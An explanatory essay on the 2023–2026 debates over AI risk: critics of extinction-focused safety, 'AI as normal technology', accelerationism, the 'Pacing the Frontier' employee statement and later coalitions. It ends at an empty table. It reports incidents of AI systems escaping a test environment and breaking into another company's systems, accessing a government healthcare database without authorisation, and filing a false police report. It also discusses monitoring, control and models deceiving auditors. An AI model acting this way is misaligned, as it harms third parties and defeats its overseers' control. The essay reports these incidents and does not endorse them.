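Loi and colleagues see the problem as unequal power between companies, governments and the people AI affects, and they propose democratic control as the remedy. AlgorithmWatch develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and its journalists investigate data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. It also tested language models during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that their safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates.

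The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives a good answer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members expected AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within two to ten years. If that is even roughly right, the people in danger are alive now, and the case for acting doesn't depend on counting trillions of descendants. They also argued that policymakers who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as though they were certain of safety.

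The charge of determinism also doesn't fit many safety advocates, since people who ask for a pause plainly believe that somebody could decide not to build the technology. It better describes Sam Altman, whom Loi and colleagues quote as being "now confident we know how to build AGI". Their criticism of the arithmetic works against strict longtermists, but many people who signed the 2023 letters had never made such calculations.

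### AI as a normal technology

In an early reply to the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any given kind of damage much sooner than a rogue AI could. They added that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In their view, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres if they really thought their current or next systems might kill everyone. If the executives thought the danger was further off, governments should start with the harms they could already reduce, and build institutions that could also handle later ones.

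Narayanan and Kapoor developed that emphasis on institutions into a full theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

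They distinguish the invention of a method from the products that firms build with it and from people's use of those products. Each step takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their plants around production lines. Mistakes cause further delay. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool had done well in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases.

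On this view, the main dangers come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, causing harms such as mass surveillance, worse working conditions and democratic decline. Developers, the businesses that use their models, and regulators therefore share responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In that scenario, an advanced AI does terrible damage by acting against its makers' intent.

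Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they would put most of the defence in email filters, browsers and staff training rather than in the model. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences for building powerful AI and bans on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). They think such limits concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a model leaks.

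The critics concede that some of their advice will make things worse if they are wrong. Spreading capable models widely helps defenders if the critics are right, but it would make a superintelligence harder to contain. This is probably the deepest practical disagreement between the critics and those who worry about superintelligence, and compromise doesn't resolve it.

AI Futures Project members replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were focusing on the slowest adopters. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a study cited in the reply found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. They argued that the most important adopters are the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately, with no regulator to slow them down.

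They also doubted that ordinary security would hold against a system much cleverer than its guards. A password good enough to stop a common criminal won't stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security but still worry about their own staff's loyalty. Similarly, the AI Futures Project wants developers to make sure an AI isn't working against them in the first place. Its members do value monitoring and control as early measures to gain time.

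Both teams therefore care a great deal about whether AI can automate AI research. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

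The position has shifted somewhat from demanding attention to present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after the essay and explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they were turning from AI's near-term effects to the medium-term future. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues criticized both executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

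The essay has reached a large audience, and Ezra Klein devoted an episode of his New York Times podcast to it, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Some skeptics of the AI companies have also criticized it. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a California State University series on AI in education, rejected the label. To someone who wants schools to be free to refuse AI, calling it "normal" can sound as if someone else has already made that decision.

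### Fear as the danger

Accelerationists treat fear of AI as the threat. Loi and colleagues cite *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as an example of this rhetoric. Andreessen declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because people will die of things that better AI could have prevented. He blamed a long campaign to demoralise society and said its names included "existential risk" and "tech ethics", which puts Gebru and the Future of Life Institute on the same side in his view. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Loi and colleagues also cite, thinks that technology is stagnating and that the "apocalyptic" threat is a world government that would hold innovation back further.

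Critics who take this view see delay as the problem. They attribute it to fear, blame regulators and the people who frighten them, and want AI built faster with fewer rules. A milder and more common version accepts some safeguards. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner credits light-touch regulation for the internet's success and opposes licences for AI, but still calls for "meaningful guardrails".

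The history of encryption gives the milder version some support. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the American government restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

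Safety advocates reply that humanity could recover from a delay but not from extinction. The pause they asked for in 2023 applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It is also hard to argue that AI will soon be powerful enough to cure most diseases but too weak to do great harm.

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on a tiny difference in how much it reduces the risk of extinction, as an invented example shows. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so a six-month pause would mean 500,000 more deaths, and that the pause would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 800,000 lives on average, so the pause would be worthwhile. If the reduction were half as large, it would save only 400,000, and the pause would not be worthwhile. Nobody can measure the reduction that accurately,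 which is the difficulty AlgorithmWatch raised. It is as much a problem for confident accelerationists as for confident longtermists.

By 2026 the case for speed rested heavily on competition between countries. In the United Nations speech that Sinha criticized, Trump said that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) shares the safety advocates' premise that AI is unlike any earlier tool, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries speed up.

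### Where the camps agree

In November 2025 the AI Futures Project's writers published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor. They still disagreed about how radically AI would change the next decade. But according to an AI-generated abstract of the article, they could all support transparency from developers, independent audits, governments that can track what the industry is doing, and keeping AI systems from autonomously controlling critical infrastructure. They also agreed that recursive self-improvement should not happen without monitoring.

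Transparency has the widest support. Gebru and her co-authors wanted it in 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful whichever view of AI is correct. Audits are nearly as popular, but critics and safety advocates would audit different things. An assessment of the kind AlgorithmWatch favours might test whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of patients. A safety advocate would want to know whether the model behind the chatbot deceives its testers or could help someone make a weapon. A model could pass one audit and fail the other, so a law that merely requires "independent audits" might satisfy only one camp.

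People disagree slightly more about liability. The pause letter's signatories and Gebru's group both wanted it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to restrictions based on predicted harm, but they warn that causes can be hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Courts also act mainly after the damage is done. That works for a wrongful arrest or a fatal diagnosis but not for extinction, so safety advocates also want tests before release.

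Despite this agreement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They suspected this was partly because resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide funding, and many agencies to work together, while a president can act alone to restrict a company.

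## How do a letter's wording and signatures determine its force?

The 2023 pause letter made a definite demand, but few people at the leading companies signed it. Chief executives who could have met such a demand signed the extinction statement that year, but made no commitments by signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, has both a request and a long list of insider signatures. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026).

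### What the signatories asked for

The statement is under 160 words. It opens with the hope that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" and the caveat that nothing guarantees this. Both an accelerationist and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could accept that sentence.

The signatories next write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They don't vouch for this belief or explain how close "close" is, and they admit that it is hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress. Their firmest claim follows, that there is "a real risk" of capabilities outpacing people's ability to understand or control the systems. They give no probability or date, don't describe what might happen after people lost control, and don't use the word "extinction".

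The signatories then give their reason to act, which is that companies, governments and the public "may need the option to buy time" to deal with "emerging risks" and put better "security measures" and oversight in place. Both "may" and "the option" hedge this claim. The signatories add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field.

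Finally, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that people could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". For this to lead to a slowdown, the government would have to support the effort, the effort would have to produce usable tools, and somebody would have to decide to use them. Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, "It is not a call to stop." The government could satisfy the request by funding research and talking to other governments, even if no company slowed down.

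The signatories also don't say what the tools are, who would control them, or what evidence would justify using them. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed, said that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some experts envision something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can verify that the other is complying.

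Some of the technical groundwork exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), points to a finding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI extremely dangerous. The finding is that someone else can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough information. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of a company's declared work and check that the results match the company's. That would help show whether its chips were doing what the company said, though it wouldn't reveal hidden chips.

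### Why "pacing" replaced "pause"

Anthropic had made a similar proposal in June, in different words. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* (2026) quotes the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The next day, the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) left out the option and described the company as urging "a global pause on development".

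The June proposal also left Anthropic open to criticism. *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down* (Outlook Business, 2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, complaining that the company warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead anyway: "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you." The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic was promoting an option it didn't plan to take, with its stock market flotation in mind.

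A pause is either on or off, which raises the question of when it starts. "Pace" is harder to attack in this way because pacing, as in a marathon, means continuing while slowing down or speeding up as needed. The word also put some distance between the statement and the 2023 pause letter, which many people in the industry had rejected. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

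The new word, "pacing", only partly distinguished the request from a call for a slowdown. A CNN story carried by ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down so that safety measures could catch up, but the signatories had asked for the means to do that later. Some sympathetic commentators also treated "pacing" as a polite synonym for "slowdown". The newsletter mtslive, in *America First* (2026), joked that a colleague had banned the word "slowdown": "They're pacing it, like a marathon."

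They had some excuse, because the signatories themselves used the word to mean very different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that people might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Grace Atwood of Anthropic hoped companies would redirect more of their research towards safety, but didn't want them to do less research.

### Saying less to get more names

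Each contentious claim in a letter gives somebody a reason not to sign. Suppose that a draft has five such claims, each of which would put off a fifth of the people who would otherwise sign, and that their objections are independent. The share who sign is then

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about a third. Cutting three of the claims raises it to 0.8² = 0.64, nearly double. These numbers are invented, and the real loss would probably be smaller, since the same people tend to object to several claims at once and some people sign texts they partly reject. But a specific demand is likely to put off executives and senior researchers in particular, because they would have to carry it out, and theirs are the names that organisers most want.

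Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the statement is on the "Pareto frontier" of this trade-off, meaning that the organisers could not have said more without losing signatures. Although he would have been more explicit himself, he believes they were right to separate preparing for a slowdown from starting one, to say "pacing", and to avoid spelling out the existential threat. People who supported the preparations could then sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time to slow down or what the main danger was.

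Nate Soares of MIRI thought the signatories were "softpedaling", and he criticized the statement clause by clause in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces. He began with the sentence about a better future that "is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 per cent. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed at once, and the engineers would look foolish if they opened a joint statement by praising what the bridge could do for commuters.

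Soares also thought "emerging risks" had a double meaning. Ordinary readers would think of models that hack other companies, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity. He objected to "security measures" because the phrase makes the problem sound manageable by normal methods, which he expects to be useless against an AI rapidly improving itself. He would have preferred to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The word "may" would already have kept signatories from committing themselves. Still, he was glad that the statement existed, and he praised its clarity about automated research.

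Mowshowitz agreed that this sentence was better but thought the word "stop" would have put off too many signatories. He considered security and oversight necessary, even if not sufficient, and was willing to argue later about whether they were enough.

The signatories' own comments support Mowshowitz on the number of signatures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought an attempt at pacing "could do more harm than good" without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. It's hard to imagine all three signing a call to stop. But Soares is right about the drawback. An official who read only the statement could not tell whether its supporters feared a run of cyberattacks or human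 extinction, which require very different policies.

The organisers reduced this disadvantage by publishing personal comments beside the common text. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic wrote in hers that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Some of the alarm that the drafters left out therefore still reached the press. But the comments also exposed disagreements, and The Decoder wrote that "signing doesn't mean agreement".

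### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list that a GitHub user made on launch day, has 1,134 signatures, of which 867 are named and 267 anonymous. On 2 August, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 in *Open letters about AI development*. The later signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company.

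Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the launch-day signatures, or 47 per cent. That evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures from three employers with the number of staff each had on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz published the results:

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

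These percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. The figure for Google is especially doubtful because Google employs far more than 10,219 people, and its signatories included a security officer in the cloud business and several ordinary software engineers. The true share is therefore below 1.9 per cent of Google, and probably of DeepMind as well.

It is unclear whether the 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff who did not sign the statement agreed with it. Some may never have seen it, and others may avoid petitions on principle. One supporter explained in *We Should Slow Down* (2026) that the petition had circulated during a vacation. Only a survey of a random sample would show what the staff thought.

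The organisers listed the most senior people first, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, several of Anthropic's founders, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Much further down were a recruiter, an account executive who sells to the public sector and a content producer at Meta. The headline total counted each of them once. As Mowshowitz noted, far more than 4 per cent of the industry's best-known people signed, so a simple percentage understates the support at the top. He also noted that nobody prominent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed.

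Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatures were anonymous. Anonymity lets people speak who fear for their jobs or dislike publicity, but readers can't tell how senior they are or ask them what they meant. The organisers also cared about how names looked. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

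### What a signature can show

A signature is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to sign than people who don't. How much readers can learn from the signatures on this statement depends on what the signatories know, what they gave up or risked by signing, and what they learned about one another.

Many of the signatories know things that outsiders can't easily observe. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, commented that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier but no longer wrote any. Reports from people in these jobs are good evidence that AI is taking over AI research, but weaker evidence about what happens next. The recruiter's signature adds little on either point. Experience in training models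 also doesn't teach people how to negotiate with China. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, acknowledged that a pacing system would be very difficult to design and could backfire.

A signature may also count as a statement against interest. People seldom make false claims that damage themselves, so an admission that hurts the speaker is more believable than one that helps. Employees who own shares in AI companies could lose a lot of money in a slowdown, which makes their support for one more convincing than a rival's would be. In this case, though, signers risked little, because the request slowed nobody down and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it the day it appeared. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to a need for such tools. OpenAI said at some point AI might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

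Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed that help to OpenAI's researchers. The endorsements probably gave the request more weight in Washington but made each employee's signature less informative, because signing did not mean defying management. Some of the comments came closer to statements against interest. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe "much more likely".

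Nobody from OpenAI signed the 2023 pause letter, while 330 of its employees signed this statement on the first day. Their opinions may well have changed, since the models had improved enormously and one had just hacked another company. But the request was also much milder, and this time their employer approved, so the increase in signatures may not be due to changed opinions alone.

John Schulman, the first name on the list, gave a third reason to sign, which was to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If most researchers at two rival companies privately want to slow down, but each thinks colleagues would laugh at the idea, they all stay quiet and take one another's silence as disagreement. A public list breaks this pattern because signers can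 see one another's names and know that others can see theirs. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped for the same effect across companies and countries because "that's when coordination becomes possible".

Whether he is right depends on what keeps the companies racing. Perhaps each races only because it isn't sure that the others would slow down too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and common knowledge could be enough to solve it. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve because each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do. If they slow down, it can overtake them, and if they race, it has to keep up. All of them would rather everybody slowed down than everybody raced, but knowing this doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. They would need a way to catch and punish cheats, which is presumably what the "technical and governance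 tools" are for. The statement's emphasis on competitive pressure fits the prisoner's dilemma better. If that is the right model, the list of names can help to start negotiations but can't replace an agreement. The list also doesn't show what people inside Chinese companies think, since the four employers with the most signatures were all American.

### The first objections

Critics responded within hours. The most common complaint, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the signatories for this. Others accused them of showing off their virtue.

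Vie McCoy of OpenAI replied that the labs could not coordinate a slowdown on their own. A company that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, and companies that agreed to stop together might violate competition law, a problem that two signatories, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, both raised. This is a good answer to the demand that one company stop, but it doesn't excuse the companies from doing more in the meantime. Schulman wanted them to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that people this senior could have proposed a date or a first draft of the criteria. It also warned that the public would hear "competitive pressure" as an unwillingness to stop making money while others still were.

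A second group of critics suspected regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry or some of its firms. The policy analyst Adam Thierer found it outrageous that the two leading labs wanted global limits on their entire sector. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who had signed, responded in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He believed that every signatory he knew was sincere, and suspected that some critics looked for hidden motives because the alternative frightened them. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposed regulatory capture. These replies are persuasive about the individuals, but sincere employees can still support a policy that ends up protecting their employer. The signatories had left nearly all the details open, and the companies' lobbyists would help to write them.

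The signatories asked for an international effort because slowing down alone seemed hopeless. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should not slow down while its competitors kept going, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between America and China would be enough to begin with. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves, but the request commits nobody to slowing down first. His question becomes serious at the next stage, because even the best verification tools are useless if Beijing refuses to use them. The day before the statement came out, China's commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories should have said openly that no plan could work without China.

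Others doubted that Washington was the right place to send the request. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters succeed when they pressure managers, as in 2023, when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board reinstate Altman. This reader added that the government was unwilling to share decisions about a military technology with international bodies, and that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had found that building the bomb gave them little say over it. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, writing that officials know they don't know which problems matter, so a credible public signal gives them "cover" to act.

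## Who allied with whom in the statements of 2025 and 2026?

In May 2023 the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the same one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In November 2026 McKibben signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Other signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and Max Tegmark, whose institute had asked for the pause.

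The sides were easier to tell apart in 2023, when AI safety advocates wrote the letters, AI ethics researchers wrote the replies, and accelerationists objected to both. By 2026, alliances depended on the issue. OpenAI sided with Anthropic on pacing but against it on open-weight models, and some of the people who signed with McKibben shared a position on Anthropic but agreed on little else.

### A prohibition with two conditions

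The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at nearly every cognitive task, at least until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition in the 2025 statement went much further than the 2023 pause letter in how long it would last. It would stay in place until somebody showed that its conditions had been met, whereas the pause would have ended after six months unless extended. But the statement covered only machines that nobody had yet built, while the letter covered the next generation of models, so a company could keep selling chatbots and training better ones for some time before the ban affected it.

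The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, as well as Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The two conditions may help to explain this range, though that is a guess, since the list gives only names. The first addresses a researcher's worry that nobody knows how to control such a system. The second would give the public a veto, which a populist could support without an opinion on the technical problem.

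Opponents argued that a ban would slow useful science and push research underground, and that it would be hard to enforce because no precise threshold separates superintelligence from very capable AI. The pause letter's threshold was also vague. Someone would also have to judge whether the first condition, scientific consensus, had been met. AI researchers disagree so much that a stubborn minority could keep the ban in force for decades, while a committee that favored lifting it might announce a consensus within a year.

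### Unions, churches and parents

The next broad coalition included organisations as well as individuals. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for "keeping humans in charge" of AI. Its website displays the logos of 42 endorsing organisations, none of them a frontier AI company. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. The Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it, as did child-safety groups such as Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, and AI safety advocates including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI. Both conservative and progressive groups are on the list, including the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

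Neither do AlgorithmWatch and Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute, two of the main critics of the earlier focus on extinction. So present harms were represented in this coalition mostly by groups that speak for the people who might suffer them, such as workers and children, and less by the researchers who had argued with safety advocates in 2023.

Groups with different concerns can easily agree on the phrase "keeping humans in charge." A teachers' union might take it to mean that schools shouldn't replace teachers with software. A parent might take it to mean that a company shouldn't design a chatbot to become a child's closest friend, and ControlAI might take it to mean that nobody should build a system people can't switch off. These problems are separate and need different remedies, but in each case the complaint is that companies are making the decision alone.

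Endorsements from organisations are useful because a union or consumer group has members, lawyers and lobbyists who can act afterwards, while a professor who signs a letter usually speaks for one person. In November 2026, three endorsers of the declaration (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) joined a fourth group in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Another endorser, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, supplied one of the lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction from a San Francisco court under a Californian law against unfair business practices.

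The complaint begins with the July escape of OpenAI's models and then lists other incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report that another agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. In 2023, critics contrasted loss of control, as a distant danger, with real harms. By the autumn of 2026 it had victims, and a consumer group could sue over it much as it could over a faulty car. Incidents like these are far less serious than extinction, but the two sides could work on them together without first agreeing on how bad the future would be.

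### Two definitions of safety

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026, brought together a different alliance. Willison reports that Microsoft led it and that 235 companies and other bodies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI signed later. The signatories opposed any move by the American government to ban or limit open-weight models on safety grounds. Willison thought their concern reasonable because the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw one of its closed models, Claude Fable 5, for a few weeks.

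The signatories framed their case in terms of safety. They warned that closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, can be breached or misused, or can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone depends on a few of these models, they argued, each becomes a single point of failure. They also argued that when a developer publishes a model's weights, a large community can study it, find its weaknesses and build safeguards.

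The signatories also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They called it a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published *Our position on open-weights models*. In it, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than America's, and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" and wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

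Microsoft's group was worried about hidden flaws and dependence on a few suppliers, and openness helps with both. Amodei was worried about hostile users. A company can cut off a customer who is planning an attack, but it can't recall weights that the attacker has already downloaded. Whether publishing a particular model helps defenders more than attackers is an empirical question, and the answer may change as models improve. The July escape gives Microsoft's group some support, because OpenAI's models were closed and, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI didn't discover what they had done until days later.

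Everyone in this argument had a stake in it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a lot to lose from cheap imitations of them.

The letter also put some old opponents on the same side. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have spent years criticizing the industry's hype, but they oppose bans on open-weight models for much the same reasons as Microsoft's group.

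### The company heads

In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees had asked for tools that would give people the option to slow AI down. Amodei's September 2026 essay went further in its title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for pacing itself rather than the option. Axios reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that other company heads supported him.

On 9 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in a widely shared post that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that the company heads' calls for a slowdown added to it.

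This was the narrowest of the alliances and potentially the most powerful, because its members ran the companies that would have to slow down. But the company heads wanted to act together, and because of competition law they needed at least the government's tolerance, which they didn't get. Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic.

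The company also had trouble saying what the government should do. In October the press obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft left out some of what the company wanted because some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay, were "so new that we are still working on if or how" to express them as policy. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but thought that offering such a weak template as late as September was a very bad sign.

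### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The centre had blamed no one in its 2023 statement on extinction risk, but this time it cast Anthropic as the villain.

According to the preamble, the statement singles out Anthropic because, although its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. In the first of the statement's three sentences, the signatories say that Anthropic warns that AI capable of recursive self-improvement might slip out of people's control and concentrate power, "yet races to build it first". In the second, they accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" after it had "quietly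 weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". In the third, they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to resist its "reckless attempt to amass power", which they say it excuses by appealing to the greater good.

In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. But six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that the centre had led the statement. Nearly 90 people had signed at the launch, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026). Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories by the next evening, and the centre's newsletter later reported more than 1,000.

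#### Who signed, and what they could mean by it

The coalition was odd. The safety advocates included Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the leaders of several PauseAI groups. Verdon came from the opposite extreme. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, signed along with several investors and programmers from the open-source world. Rumman Chowdhury and the philosopher Émile Torres came from AI ethics. Torres campaigns against "TESCREAL", a label for a group of philosophies, including longtermism, that Torres blames for the race to build AGI. Three Fields Medalists, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed.

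Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". He said they were all alarmed by any company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good".

Hinton and Bengio aren't among the ninety or so names on the website, and neither are Gebru, Emily Bender, Narayanan or Kapoor. They may have refused, or nobody may have asked them.

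The statement's wording let such a range of people sign it. It says that Anthropic *warns* that self-improving AI could escape control, without asserting that it could, so somebody who finds the warning absurd can sign next to somebody who finds it much too mild. Several other phrases work the same way. The readings below are plausible interpretations, and no signatory has to hold either of them.

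| Phrase | What a safety advocate could mean | What an accelerationist or open-source supporter could mean |
|---|---|---|
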